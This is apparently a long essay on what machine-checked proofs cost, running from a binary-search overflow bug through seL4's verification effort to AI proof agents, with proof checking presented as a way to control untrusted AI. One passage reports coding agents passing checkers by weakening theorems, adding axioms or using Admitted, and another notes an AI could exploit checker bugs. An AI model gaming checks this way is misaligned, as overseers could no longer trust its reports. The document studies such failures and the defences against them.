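# The Cost of Machine-Checked Proof and Whether Systems That Must Prove Their Output Can Compete

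## What a proof obligation is and who has to pay for it

Formal verification means stating precisely what a program must do and then proving, in a form that a machine can check, that the program does it on every possible input. Testing checks only some inputs, so it can miss bugs on the ones nobody thought to try. Programmers have known how to write such proofs for decades but have mostly not done so, because the proofs took more expert labour than preventing the bugs was worth to them.

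Some AI researchers also want to use machine-checked proof to let a system that nobody trusts write code, design hardware or plan actions. They would release only the outputs that come with a proof that a small, simple program has checked. In theory, nobody would then need to know what the AI is up to. But people will do this only if the proofs are cheap enough, since an unproved alternative is usually available. A single line of code can show where the costs come from.

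### One line of binary search

Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, throwing away the half that cannot hold the number, and repeating. The program keeps two positions, `lo` and `hi`, for the ends of the stretch it has not yet ruled out, and on each round it needs the position halfway between them. The obvious way to write this is:

`mid = (lo + hi) / 2`

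Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that that line worked in Java's standard library for about nine years and then broke someone's program. A Java integer has 32 bits, one of them for the sign, so its maximum is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number. The bug appears only in lists of roughly a billion elements or more, which were hard to imagine in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

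A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do. For the midpoint step it could be this:

*For all integers lo and hi with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ 2³¹ − 1, the line computes a value mid with lo ≤ mid ≤ hi, and no intermediate result leaves the 32-bit range.*

Putting the code and the specification side by side yields proof obligations. Each is one logical statement that somebody has to prove before the code counts as meeting its specification. The obvious line produces this one, among others:

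0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ 2³¹ − 1 ⟹ lo + hi ≤ 2³¹ − 1

The statement is false. SBV, a Haskell library that passes such statements to an automatic solver, returns the counterexample lo = 2,147,475,456 and hi = 2,147,483,646. Their sum is 4,294,959,102, which is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, so the computer stores −8,194 instead (the sum minus 2³²). Half of that is −4,097, which is not a valid position in any list.

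The repair is to add half the distance to the lower end:

`mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2`

The proof uses the distance d = hi − lo. Because lo ≤ hi, d is not negative, and because lo ≥ 0, d is no larger than hi, so the subtraction stays in range. Half of d, rounded down, lies between 0 and d. Adding lo therefore gives a number between lo and lo + d = hi, and hi is at most 2³¹ − 1 by assumption. The proof covers about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of numbers, which a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 73 years to check.

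Dasdan (2026), in *Binary Search Variants*, ran both lines through Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny rejected the obvious line, warning that an assertion might not hold, and accepted the repaired one.

Bloch's line descends from a program in *Programming Pearls*, a textbook by Jon Bentley, who had both proved the program correct and tested it. The proof was sound, but it treated `lo` and `hi` as ordinary whole numbers, which never overflow, while integers on a real machine can.

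The same mistake is easy to make today. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so Dasdan had to add the overflow condition by hand as an extra assertion. Gobra, a verifier for Go, ignores overflow unless the user turns the check on, according to its documentation page *Overflow Checking*. With the check on, Gobra accepts one version of the search for 64-bit integers but rejects the same program for 32-bit integers. The trusted base is everything that people assume correct without proving it, and here it includes an assumption about how the computer adds.

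### Why the prover can be a stranger

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom, is an assumption, or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. A checker is a small program that confirms that every line meets this condition. Checking is mechanical, and a proof twice as long takes about twice as long to check. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, describe a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath system that can check any proof in standard set theory.

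Finding a proof is much harder than checking one because the number of candidate texts grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of length 20. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) connects this to NP, the class of problems in which finding a solution may take about 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, while the number of steps needed to check one grows only as a fixed power of n. In practice, nobody searches blindly. Tegmark and Omohundro note that splitting one proof of length 2n into two independent pieces of length n cuts the search from 2²ⁿ candidates to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that reduces about a trillion candidates to about two million. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who spent years trying to make formal methods scale, suspects that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving a hard puzzle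 by brute force, and that this is why language models are good at it. Even so, somebody still has to find the proof, and checking it is trivial by comparison.

The gap between the two tasks makes it unnecessary to trust the generator, which is the program, person or AI that proposes an output and its proof. The generator can be incompetent, careless or hostile, and a working checker will still reject a bad proof. Donaldson sums up the damage a hallucinating model can do as wasted time and resources. A verified-output system combines a generator with a checker and releases only outputs whose proofs the checker accepts.

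Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, built an early system for proof-carrying code. Outsiders could submit small programs for filtering network packets to an operating system's kernel, the core program with full control of the machine. Each program had to carry a proof that it obeyed the kernel's published safety policy. The kernel checked the proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the program without further supervision. Necula and Lee named generating the proofs as the main practical difficulty. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified proof checker inside the kernel for BPF programs, the descendants of those packet filters.

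A checker still can't detect when people have specified the wrong property, as Bentley's readers found out.

The other is the checker. Lean, a proof assistant (software that people or AI systems use to write and check proofs), keeps its checker, called the kernel, to a few thousand lines for this reason. Yet the blog post Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Lean accepted a "refutation" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in the kernel. Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it too. Carneiro (2025), in *Lean4Lean*, found and fixed a separate soundness bug while verifying Lean's checker in Lean itself, and slides from Lean (2026) list several independent kernels that cross-check one another. Such bugs are rare, and people fix them quickly once they surface. They matter more when a powerful AI generates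 the proofs, because a search for anything the checker will accept can also find its bugs.

### Powerful AI behind a small checker

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed letting the most capable AI systems write the code and the proof, but never the checker. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them fill in what they forgot. Hardware would enforce these rules. A graphics processor would run only code with a valid proof, a DNA synthesiser would accept only orders with one, and drones, chip factories and laboratories would have similar checks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover the knowledge and algorithms, and other tools to turn these into ordinary code that a proof can cover. That code would be deployed instead of the neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify.

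*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of such designs with three parts. A safety specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable, a world model describes how the AI's outputs cause effects, and a verifier provides a guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. A full proof is one kind of guarantee, but a sound upper bound on the probability of failure also counts.

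The world model plays the same role as 32-bit arithmetic in the midpoint example, but it has to cover far more. For a DNA synthesiser, it has to relate molecules to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proved policy keeps to its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and there are a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 percent, so even a flawless proof would give poor assurance.

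The proposal promises that, if the specification and the model are good, people can use a capable AI without having to trust it. They don't need to know what it is thinking or judge its motives, and the guarantee does not weaken as the AI gets smarter. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding Donaldson's current project, which aims to build proved software for running language models, under a call with the slogan "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

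Some people doubted early on that this could work. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), thought that an advanced AI with a proof of good behaviour would have to be fictitious because it would need an infeasible amount of computation. That objection applies most strongly to proofs about the AI itself. A verified-output system needs only a proof about a specific output, such as a piece of code or a molecule, and not about the AI's internal workings.

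Tegmark and Omohundro argue that there is no safe substitute for proof. They reason from a theorem of Gödel's that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a hostile superintelligence may find out how. But the theorem doesn't limit the length of a proof, and longer proofs cost more. They are relaxed about the cost, which they compare with world output of 105 trillion dollars a year, asking whether survival is worth one trillion or fifty. This is a reasonable question for humanity as a whole, but no company faces it when choosing between two ways to ship a product.

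Dalrymple and colleagues take more seriously the incentive for developers to skip costly safety measures, a problem they call a "safety tax". They want their systems to stay competitive with AI that carries no guarantees. They hope the costs will spread out over time, because each new system should be cheap to verify once good specifications and verification methods exist. They also conceded in 2024 that guaranteeing even fairly simple properties of software demanded highly specialised labour.

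### The verification tax

The verification tax is everything extra that a proved system requires compared with an unproved one for the same job. It has four parts, which do not rise and fall together.

The obvious cost is money, which pays for experts' hours or an AI's computing to write specifications and proofs and keep them up to date. Even Dasdan's simplest binary search in Dafny has ten lines of conditions and proof hints alongside about eleven lines of working code.

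A firm that can afford proofs may still miss a deadline because of them. Donaldson cites engineers at Amazon Web Services who had proofs for an authorisation system, the software that decides who may do what. As the code grew, the proofs became so brittle that they delayed deployments.

Lost speed means that the finished program runs slower. The repaired midpoint does one more operation than the original. Bloch offered a version that is probably faster, which adds the two numbers as unsigned integers and then halves the result. It is also correct, since the sum is at most 2³² − 2 and an unsigned 32-bit integer can hold values up to 2³² − 1. SBV proves it as easily as the slower one. In larger programs, the fast version is often much harder to prove than the plain one, which tempts developers to ship the plain one. A proof can also make a program faster, because the program then needs no safety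 checks while it runs. Necula and Lee's packet filters ran faster than the rival designs in their comparison for this reason.

A proved system may do less, and this loss of scope is the easiest to overlook. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, gives the extreme case of a compiler that answers every program with an error message, which meets the definition of a verified compiler, "although useless". Milder losses are common. In February, an AI agent converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompression returns the original data, but only for inputs under one gibibyte. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) attributes this limit to how the AI had built its proof. The theorem on Lean's slides in June lets the user choose the limit.

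The February essay also rejects the view that verification is a tax on development. It argues that if AI can produce proved software as easily as unproved software, verification becomes an advantage because it eliminates months of testing. Whether AI can do this is a question of fact, and the answer can differ for each of the four parts.

### Proving once, proving every output, proving every change

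How often the bill arrives depends on what the proof is about. Compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions for the machine, make the choice clear, and Leroy sets it out in symbols. Write S for a source program, C for the compiled code, and S ≈ C for "C behaves as S requires". One way is to prove the compiler itself, once:

for all S and C, Compile(S) = C ⟹ S ≈ C

Proving a compiler correct is a big job, but the proof then covers every program it compiles without further proof work. The alternative is to leave the compiler unproved and check each translation, either with a validator, a second program that compares the source S with the compiled code C, or by having the compiler attach a proof to its output. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler with a proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler. This combination takes less work when the validator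 is much smaller and simpler than the compiler.

A validator will reject some correct translations, because no validator can recognise every one. Leroy suggests using the unoptimised code when that happens, so that a missing proof results in slower code. Without a fallback, the user gets an error, and the compiler handles fewer programs.

A modern AI model is very different from the small programs that can be proved correct, so most versions of the AI proposal require a separate proof for each output. Specifications, libraries of proved facts and the checker can be reused, but the need for new proofs limits how much of the work can be spread over time. *Some Issues on Incremental Abstraction-Carrying Code* describes the attraction of proof-carrying code as reducing the work of a program's receiver from proving to checking. The supplier does all the proving, and gains nothing from the guarantee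 unless the receiver insists on it or pays extra for it.

When a proved program changes, even by one line, some of the old proof may no longer apply. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979, in a passage Donaldson quotes, that there was no reason to expect a modified program to be any easier to verify than the original. Real software changes every week, so if they were right, keeping it proved takes continual work. Donaldson thinks that language models, which are getting good at repairing broken proofs, may greatly weaken this argument. A self-improving AI would face the same continual work with every improvement under a proof gate, a rule that it may adopt a change to itself only with an accepted proof that the change meets a stated condition.

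## What proofs cost when people wrote them

Before AI systems could write proofs, the fullest record of what a large proof cost came from seL4, a type of operating-system kernel called a microkernel. It does only the few jobs that need full control of the machine, while device drivers and everything else run as ordinary programs. A Sydney team from the research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales wrote seL4 in about 8,700 lines of C and, in July 2009, finished proving that the code does what its specification requires.

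The proof came to about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. On paper it would make a stack about half a metre high, according to the team's own figures (Trustworthy Systems, *Proof Statistics*). The proof covers about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of code. The team had to assume that the start-up code and another 600 lines of assembly were correct.

### Half a day per line

The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the permitted results of each operation. A prototype in the programming language Haskell, which a tool translates into Isabelle, defines the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code that runs. The team proved in two steps that the Haskell design does only what the specification allows and that the C code does only what the design allows.

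*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that designing and building the kernel took 2.2 person-years, including only two months for the C code. Proving it correct took 20.5 person-years. Of those, 9 went into general tools and proof libraries, about half a person-year into the specifications, 8 into the first proof step and 3 into the second.

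A person-year has roughly 220 working days, so the cost per line is:

20.5 person-years × 220 days ÷ 8,700 lines ≈ 0.52 days

The proof, including its tools and libraries, took half a working day per line of C. Design and coding took less than half an hour per line. If the tools and libraries already exist, only the 11 person-years for the two proof steps remain, and each line takes a little over two hours.

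Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its proof began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144. It also made later theorems easier to prove, because once the C code is proved to follow the abstract specification, many facts about the specification carry over to the code without further work. Proving integrity, meaning that no program can change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that a proof directly about the C code would have taken ten times as long. Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, much of it spent reworking the specification so that the property would carry over.

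### One kernel, several prices

Published costs for this work range from $127 to $700 a line. The highest figure comes from Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, which counts 25 person-years, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) gives a range of $200 to $400. Potts worked for General Dynamics, a defence contractor that sold a related kernel, and three of the seL4 researchers were co-authors. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, another of seL4's creators, gives a figure of "less than $400".

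| Price per line | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | Klein | All 25 person-years |
| Under $350 | Klein | The 12 person-years on the kernel's own proof |
| About $230 | Klein | An estimated repeat by the same team, 8 to 10 person-years |
| $362 | Klein and colleagues | 22.7 person-years of building, tools and proof |
| $127 | Klein and colleagues | An estimated repeat for a new kernel, 8 person-years including building it |
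| $200–400 | Potts and colleagues | From an estimated repeat at about half the cost up to the original $362 |
| Under $400 | microkerneldude | The 2014 total, supposedly without one-off tools |

The $700 and $362 figures both include the research and differ mainly in the price of labour. At $700 a line, 8,700 lines cost about $6.1 million, or $244,000 for each of 25 person-years. At $362 a line, they cost about $3.1 million, or $139,000 for each of 22.7 person-years. The extra 2.3 person-years explain only about a tenth of the increase. The $362 figure is close to the "under $350" figure, but it covers nearly twice as much work at a much lower rate per person-year.

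Heiser's description is slightly wrong, because the $362 does include the one-off tools. Without those 9 person-years, the cost at the 2014 rate is about $218 a line. Potts and colleagues also list $78 a line for the security proofs. Adding that to $362 makes $440, which is above their range.

Person-years are therefore the safer unit. They don't depend on salaries or overheads, and anyone can see whether a total includes the 9 person-years spent on tools.

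### Against a certified kernel and an ordinary one

The team most liked to compare seL4 with products certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme that rates product security at seven levels. By an industry rule of thumb, level 6 costs $1,000 per line of code, or $8.7 million for a kernel of seL4's size. (The team's original 2009 paper said $10,000 per line, which Klein and colleagues later called a typo.) Even level 7 does not require a formal proof connecting the design to the code, so seL4 appears to give more assurance for less money.

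Klein conceded that this comparison is "not entirely fair". The Common Criteria mostly concern security properties, while the seL4 proof covers correct behaviour in general, and proof is only one part of certification. Heiser traces the $1,000 figure to the company Green Hills, which used it for the full cost of its own high-assurance kernel, including outside evaluation, which the seL4 figures leave out. The comparison still shows that proof was competitive where customers already paid for very high assurance, but few software projects have such customers.

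For everyone else, the relevant comparison is with a kernel that has no proof. Pistachio, an earlier microkernel of the same family, was developed at a university in similar circumstances and took about 6 person-years. Heiser judged that seL4 took only two to three times as much effort. That is right if the work on tools is left out, since seL4 took 2.2 person-years to build and 11.5 to specify and prove, for a total of 13.7, or 2.3 times Pistachio's effort. With the tools included, the factor is 3.8. Klein (2016), in *Proof Engineering*, also gave a factor of two to three over good embedded software.

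Klein and colleagues made a second comparison, using a standard program that estimates development effort from the size of the code. It estimated that a kernel like seL4, with no assurance, would take 4 person-years. They expected a repeat of the whole project to take 8, with 6 for the proof and 2 for the kernel, so proof would double the effort. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, puts the factor at about five. Both are reasonable readings of the same accounts. The factor of five roughly compares the 20.5 person-years the team actually spent on proof with the estimated 4, while the factor of two is based on what they expected to spend the next time.

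Trustworthy Systems likewise expected a repeat to take less than 10 person-years. These estimates are plausible because the tools existed and the team had already made its mistakes. But they are the team's own forecasts, and Klein's explicitly assumes the same people would do the work. A company starting from scratch could download the libraries but would have to find or train experts.

### What a line count leaves out

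Most other projects have published better figures for proof size than for labour. The usual measure is the proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof per line of program. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) collects the following sizes, in thousands of lines. In the "interactive" projects, people guided the proof step by step. In the "automatic" ones, they wrote conditions and hints, and a solver completed the proofs.

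| System | Method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof-to-code ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, microkernel | Interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 |
| CertiKOS, concurrent kernel | Interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 |
| SeKVM, hypervisor | Interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 |
| Ironclad, kernel with libraries and applications | Automatic | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 |
| Unnamed Rust system | Automatic | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 |
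| Another unnamed Rust system | Automatic | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 |

The 165,000 lines for seL4 are those that people wrote by hand. The familiar 200,000 include some that tools generated.

Heiser compiled these figures to persuade people to stop comparing the ratios. A low ratio may mean that the tools are good or that the theorem is weak. For example, one could prove only that a sorting function's output has the right length and is in ascending order, but a function that ignores the numbers in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. If one also proves that every output number occurs in the input, the function could still turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. Ruling that out requires proving that each number occurs equally often in both lists. Each added condition makes the specification and the proof longer while the code stays the same, so the ratio rises.

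Project Everest is even harder to fit into such a table. Microsoft Research began it in 2016 with the French institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University, to replace the software behind secure web connections with proved versions. Twenty-five researchers and engineers signed up at the start, with varying degrees of involvement, for a planned five years. Project Everest (2025) describes the result after nearly nine years as 1.3 million lines in F\*, a language that combines programs and proofs. Each full rebuild takes about two hours on a server and requires a solver to prove about 622,000 obligations.

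Its largest body of hand-written source that becomes running code, the cryptographic library HACL\*, has about 245,000 lines and produces 135,000 lines of C and assembly. That is only 1.8 lines of source, including both program and proof, for each line produced. Cryptography suits this approach because its routines have clear mathematical specifications and one general proof can often cover several versions of the code. The team was less successful with the handshake, in which two computers agree on keys. They wrote a detailed pen-and-paper proof of its security but never turned it into a machine-checked proof of their code because priorities shifted within the large team, a difficulty that line ratios don't measure.

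### Why effort grows with the square

Most of the effort on seL4 went into invariants, which are properties that hold before and after every operation, for example that no two objects in memory overlap. The first proof step took 8 person-years, with 80 percent of the work spent establishing invariants and 20 percent showing that the design matched the specification. A team at UCLA had reached the same conclusion in the 1970s, when they tried to prove a version of Unix correct and finished about a fifth of the implementation proofs in 5 person-years.

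Invariants take a lot of work to prove because every operation has to preserve every one of them. Suppose each new feature adds one operation and one invariant. Ten features then give 10 × 10 = 100 things to prove, and twenty features give 400. Real kernels are not this regular, but the parts of a microkernel do depend heavily on one another. Heiser jokingly defines a microkernel as what is left after all the easy parts are removed.

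Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, tested whether real proofs grow this way. Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, explains the method in detail. The data were 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) with more than 215,000 lines of proof. They came from four parts of the seL4 work and two unrelated Isabelle projects. For each lemma, Matichuk counted the distinct definitions needed to state it, including the definitions behind those definitions. Call this number S. The proof size P is the number of lines needed to state and prove the lemma, together with all the lemmas from the same project on which it relies. In each project the relation followed a quadratic curve:

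P ≈ aS² + bS + c

The numbers a, b and c vary by project. For large S the first term dominates, so doubling the size of the statement roughly quadruples the size of the proof.

How well the curve fits depends on how one counts. R², the share of the variation in proof size that the curve accounts for, ranged from 0.154 to 0.845 on the raw counts. The worst fits came from lemmas that mention something large without using it. For example, "C is either true or false" has a one-line proof however complicated C is. When Matichuk left out definitions that the proof never used, R² rose to between 0.73 and 0.937. (*Provably Trustworthy Systems* prints a slightly lower 0.694 for one of the six projects.) This second count requires a finished proof, so it can explain proof size but not predict it. A proof engineer could approximate the count in advance by leaving out whatever looks irrelevant.

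The quadratic pattern does not hold for all formal proofs. Other researchers examined about 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs and found that only about 50 fitted a quadratic curve well, though software verification was heavily represented among those. No formula could work for every theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state but took more than 350 years to prove, and a programmer could easily write a short program whose correctness depends on it.

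Lines of proof are also a fair guide to effort. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues compared person-weeks with lines of proof in nine projects connected with seL4 and found a strong linear relation, both for whole projects and for individuals, with R² values of 0.914 and 0.93 for two of the fits. Twice as much proof therefore takes about twice as much work, although the rate differs between people. Another study of seL4 found that the size of an operation's specification grows linearly with the size of its C code, with correlations above 0.9.

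Together, the three relations imply that effort rises with the square of the program's size. If that held exactly, a kernel ten times as large as seL4 and just as tangled would need a hundred times the labour. The 11 person-years for the two proof steps would become 1,100, and the labour per line would rise from about two hours to nearly three days. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and the studies did not all measure the same things. The size of a lemma's statement, for instance, is not the same as the length of a specification. Still, one clearly cannot estimate the effort for every program by multiplying its length by half a day per line.

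The way out is to divide the program. If a specification of size S splits into k independent modules of size S/k, the leading term becomes:

k × a(S/k)² = aS²/k

Splitting a system into ten modules would then cut the proof effort to a tenth, not counting the work of proving that the modules fit together. Klein expected application software to be much easier to split into modules than a microkernel. Heiser doubts that anyone can split up seL4, and has found that supposedly similar but more modular systems are always less general or slower.

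### Keeping the proof valid

The seL4 team kept changing the kernel after 2009, and a machine rechecks the proofs after every change. New features first go into an experimental branch. If the team moves one into the main kernel, it must repair the proof, so the developers talk to the proof engineers beforehand.

The cost of a repair depended far more on how many invariants a change disturbed than on how many lines it touched. Klein and colleagues give several examples:

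- Small local optimisations that took about a day to write took one person two or three days to prove. In one case the existing invariants showed that a 20-line patch needed only a single line.
- A new system call that combines several existing ones took a day to design and write, and about a week of proof work.
- Interrupts and a new way of managing memory took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to prove, or about a third of all the verification work up to then.
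- A new kind of single-use permission for sending replies changed less than 5 percent of the code. It broke basic assumptions about permissions, and the repair took about one person-year, 17 percent of the original proof effort.

These cases are partial evidence against the 1979 argument that a modified program is no easier to verify than the original, since even the worst change took much less work than a new proof. But the last example shows why a manager would find upkeep hard to budget for, because the size of the change didn't indicate how much work it would take. In return, the team no longer has to fix implementation bugs in the proved code, which is a large part of maintaining ordinary software.

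The proofs and specifications also grew as the team added theorems and supported new hardware. They had reached 480,000 lines by 2014 and later passed 600,000.

### Cogent

Before AI provers, members of the seL4 team tried to reduce this effort by designing a new programming language, Cogent. A Cogent program consists of mathematical functions with no hidden effects on memory. The compiler produces C code and a machine-checked proof that the C code matches the Cogent program, so people have to prove only that the Cogent program meets its specification. On seL4, proving the comparable step down to C had taken 3 of the 11 person-years.

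Cogent also makes the remaining proof easier. Its type system requires a program to use certain values exactly once, so two parts of the program cannot change the same memory through separate references. On seL4, people had to prove by hand that objects did not overlap and that pointers led to valid ones. In return, programmers give up loops and recursion, and they cannot express some common data structures. Those have to go into a separate C library, which needs its own proof.

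The team tried Cogent on BilbyFs, a file system for flash memory, and proved two of its operations correct. The first, which writes pending changes to storage, took 300 lines of Cogent and 5,700 lines of proof. The second, which looks up a file's record, took 200 lines of Cogent and 1,800 lines of proof. The work took about 0.69 person-months per 100 lines, 58 percent less than the 1.65 for seL4.

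The team claimed a saving of only a third to a half, and was right to be cautious. Finishing the file system could have revealed more invariants, which would have increased the effort for the two operations already proved. A file system also divides into modules more easily than a kernel, and if effort grows with the square of code size, small pieces take disproportionately little effort. Cogent would not have made seL4 much easier to prove, because Cogent's memory rules would have pushed much of the kernel into the hand-proved C library.

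Heiser was nevertheless confident in 2016 that within a few years proved software would cost no more than ordinary software. By April 2025 he thought solvers made proofs perhaps five times cheaper where they worked, but he saw "a snowball's chance in hell" of their verifying anything as complex as seL4 soon. He was writing about conventional solvers, not language models that write proofs.

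## How AI provers work and what one proof costs

An AI prover is a language model that writes proofs for a checker, and it works differently from the solvers Heiser had in mind. It usually runs as an agent, meaning it can use tools such as file search and the checker itself. Between 2019 and early 2026, automatic provers for Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant like Lean and Isabelle, typically proved 12 to 48 percent of the theorems researchers gave them.

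Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tried something simpler than most of those systems. They gave Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. One of these lemmas can take an expert hours or days to prove. The agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, proved all of them without human help.

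### From goal to accepted proof

Kan and colleagues deleted the human proof of each lemma, left its statement in place, and had the agent write a new proof. The work on one lemma goes like this:

1. The agent reads the goal, meaning the statement it has to prove, and the definitions that the goal uses.
2. It searches the project's files for earlier lemmas that might help.
3. It writes a complete proof into the file.
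4. A program around the agent runs the checker.
5. If the checker rejects the proof, the program sends back the line that failed, the error message and the goal that was still open there. The agent revises the proof and tries again, up to 30 times.

Suppose the agent is proving that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", and in its last step it tries to prove Q with the assumption P. The proof checker's reply identifies that step and the unproved goal Q, and the agent can use this information to fix the proof. On Iris, 79 percent of the lemmas needed no retry, and the most any lemma needed was 28. The average lemma took a little over five minutes and the slowest took 4.7 hours. Kan and colleagues used a flat-rate subscription, so they report times but no price per lemma.

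Better error reports save money. When Rocq's command line reports an error, it leaves out the open goal and the available assumptions. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Rocq agent that receives this information with each error. Rocq also stops at the first error, so the agent temporarily skips the broken part of the proof and collects up to two more errors. With both features, the agent cost 26 percent less than without them, and 91 percent of its attempts succeeded instead of 87 percent.

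An agent can also satisfy the checker without proving the original theorem. It can weaken the theorem, add an axiom that assumes the answer, or use Rocq's command `Admitted`, which accepts an unfinished proof. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that general coding agents did this on hard problems. RAIN's developers therefore compare the theorem before and after the run and reject new axioms and unfinished proofs. A verified-output system needs the same safeguards, and they become part of its trusted base.

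### Why the conversation costs more than the proof

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Each time the agent uses a tool, it sends the model the whole conversation so far. If every call adds t tokens, n calls send:

t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1)/2

If each call adds 1,000 new tokens and resends all the earlier ones, 20 calls send 210,000 tokens in total and 40 calls send 820,000. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the input bill.

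*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the token use and cost of an agent that Amazon built for Isabelle. For each competition problem it solved, the agent sent the model about 3.3 million tokens, and the model wrote only 40,000. AI companies charge less for text they have recently processed. The agent cost $17.50 per problem without that discount and would have cost about $4.60 with it.

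Xu and colleagues cut the number of calls by changing how the agent edits a proof. Most agents keep the proof in a text file. After each edit, the agent runs the checker, gets a line number, opens the file at that line and asks for the goal there, which takes several calls. The edit also shifts later lines, so the agent must find its place again.

Their own agent, AoA, keeps the proof as a tree. Each step is a node, with the goals it leaves open beneath it. The model adds, changes or deletes a node with a single call, and the reply shows which goals changed. To prove a fact about search trees by induction, for example, the model adds an induction step and gets back two goals, one for an empty tree and one for a tree with branches.

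The table compares the two agents on problems that both solved, assuming the same discount for both. MiniF2F consists mostly of competition mathematics, and NTP4VC-Pearl of proof obligations from small but difficult programs.

| Benchmark and model | Tool calls, Amazon | Tool calls, AoA | Cost, Amazon | Cost, AoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F, Opus 4.8 | 157 | 18 | $4.60 | $1.00 |
| NTP4VC-Pearl, Opus 4.8 | 239 | 37 | $8.10 | $3.60 |
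| NTP4VC-Pearl, GPT-5.5 | 194 | 50 | $6.60 | $2.20 |

AoA was 2.3 to 4.7 times cheaper. On MiniF2F, both agents sent between 20,000 and 27,000 tokens per call, so AoA saved money by making fewer calls. The tree may not account for all of the saving, because AoA also uses a new proof language that leaves small steps to automatic solvers, and Xu and colleagues had no fair way to test the two changes separately.

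### General agents, specialists and routing

Kan's agent had no special strategy for proofs, which raises the question of whether specialised provers are still worth building. Zhou and colleagues compared RAIN with general coding agents on 100 theorems from open-source Rocq projects, with ten attempts at each. The costs below are averages per attempt, counting only theorems that both RAIN and the agent it was compared with solved at least once.

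| Model | Agent | Successful attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RAIN | 89.8% | $0.014 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 85.7% | $0.028 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | OpenCode | 86.3% | $0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | RAIN | 92.7% | $0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 94.7% | $0.62 |

The specialist is cheaper, but with a strong model it proves slightly less. The choice of model affects cost much more. RAIN costs about 36 times as much with GPT-5.4 as with DeepSeek and proves only three percentage points more.

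That suggests trying the cheap model first. One attempt at each of 1,000 obligations would cost about $515 with GPT-5.4 and $14 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek would leave about 100 unproved, and passing those to GPT-5.4 would add about $50. The real saving would be smaller because the remaining obligations are harder than average.

Yao and colleagues built a prover for Lean, CoCo-Prover, that makes such choices as it goes. A router sorts all the open goals into groups of similar ones and sends each group to one of four specialists. One is an automatic search that uses no language model. Another writes proofs, a third proposes helper lemmas that several goals can share, and the last looks for false goals and dead ends. The router also sets how much reasoning to use.

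With GPT-5.6-Terra, CoCo-Prover cost up to 30.9 percent less than Humanize, its strongest rival. That saving came on 157 problems that both solved, which cost $94 with CoCo-Prover and $137 with Humanize. On another benchmark, CoCo-Prover saved only 1.3 percent. In a separate test on 30 problems, removing the router, which chooses the right specialist, raised the cost by 40 percent. Removing the lemma planner, which finds facts to share, raised it by 42 percent and left three problems unsolved, so the planner contributed at least as much as the router.

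### From one attempt to a whole program

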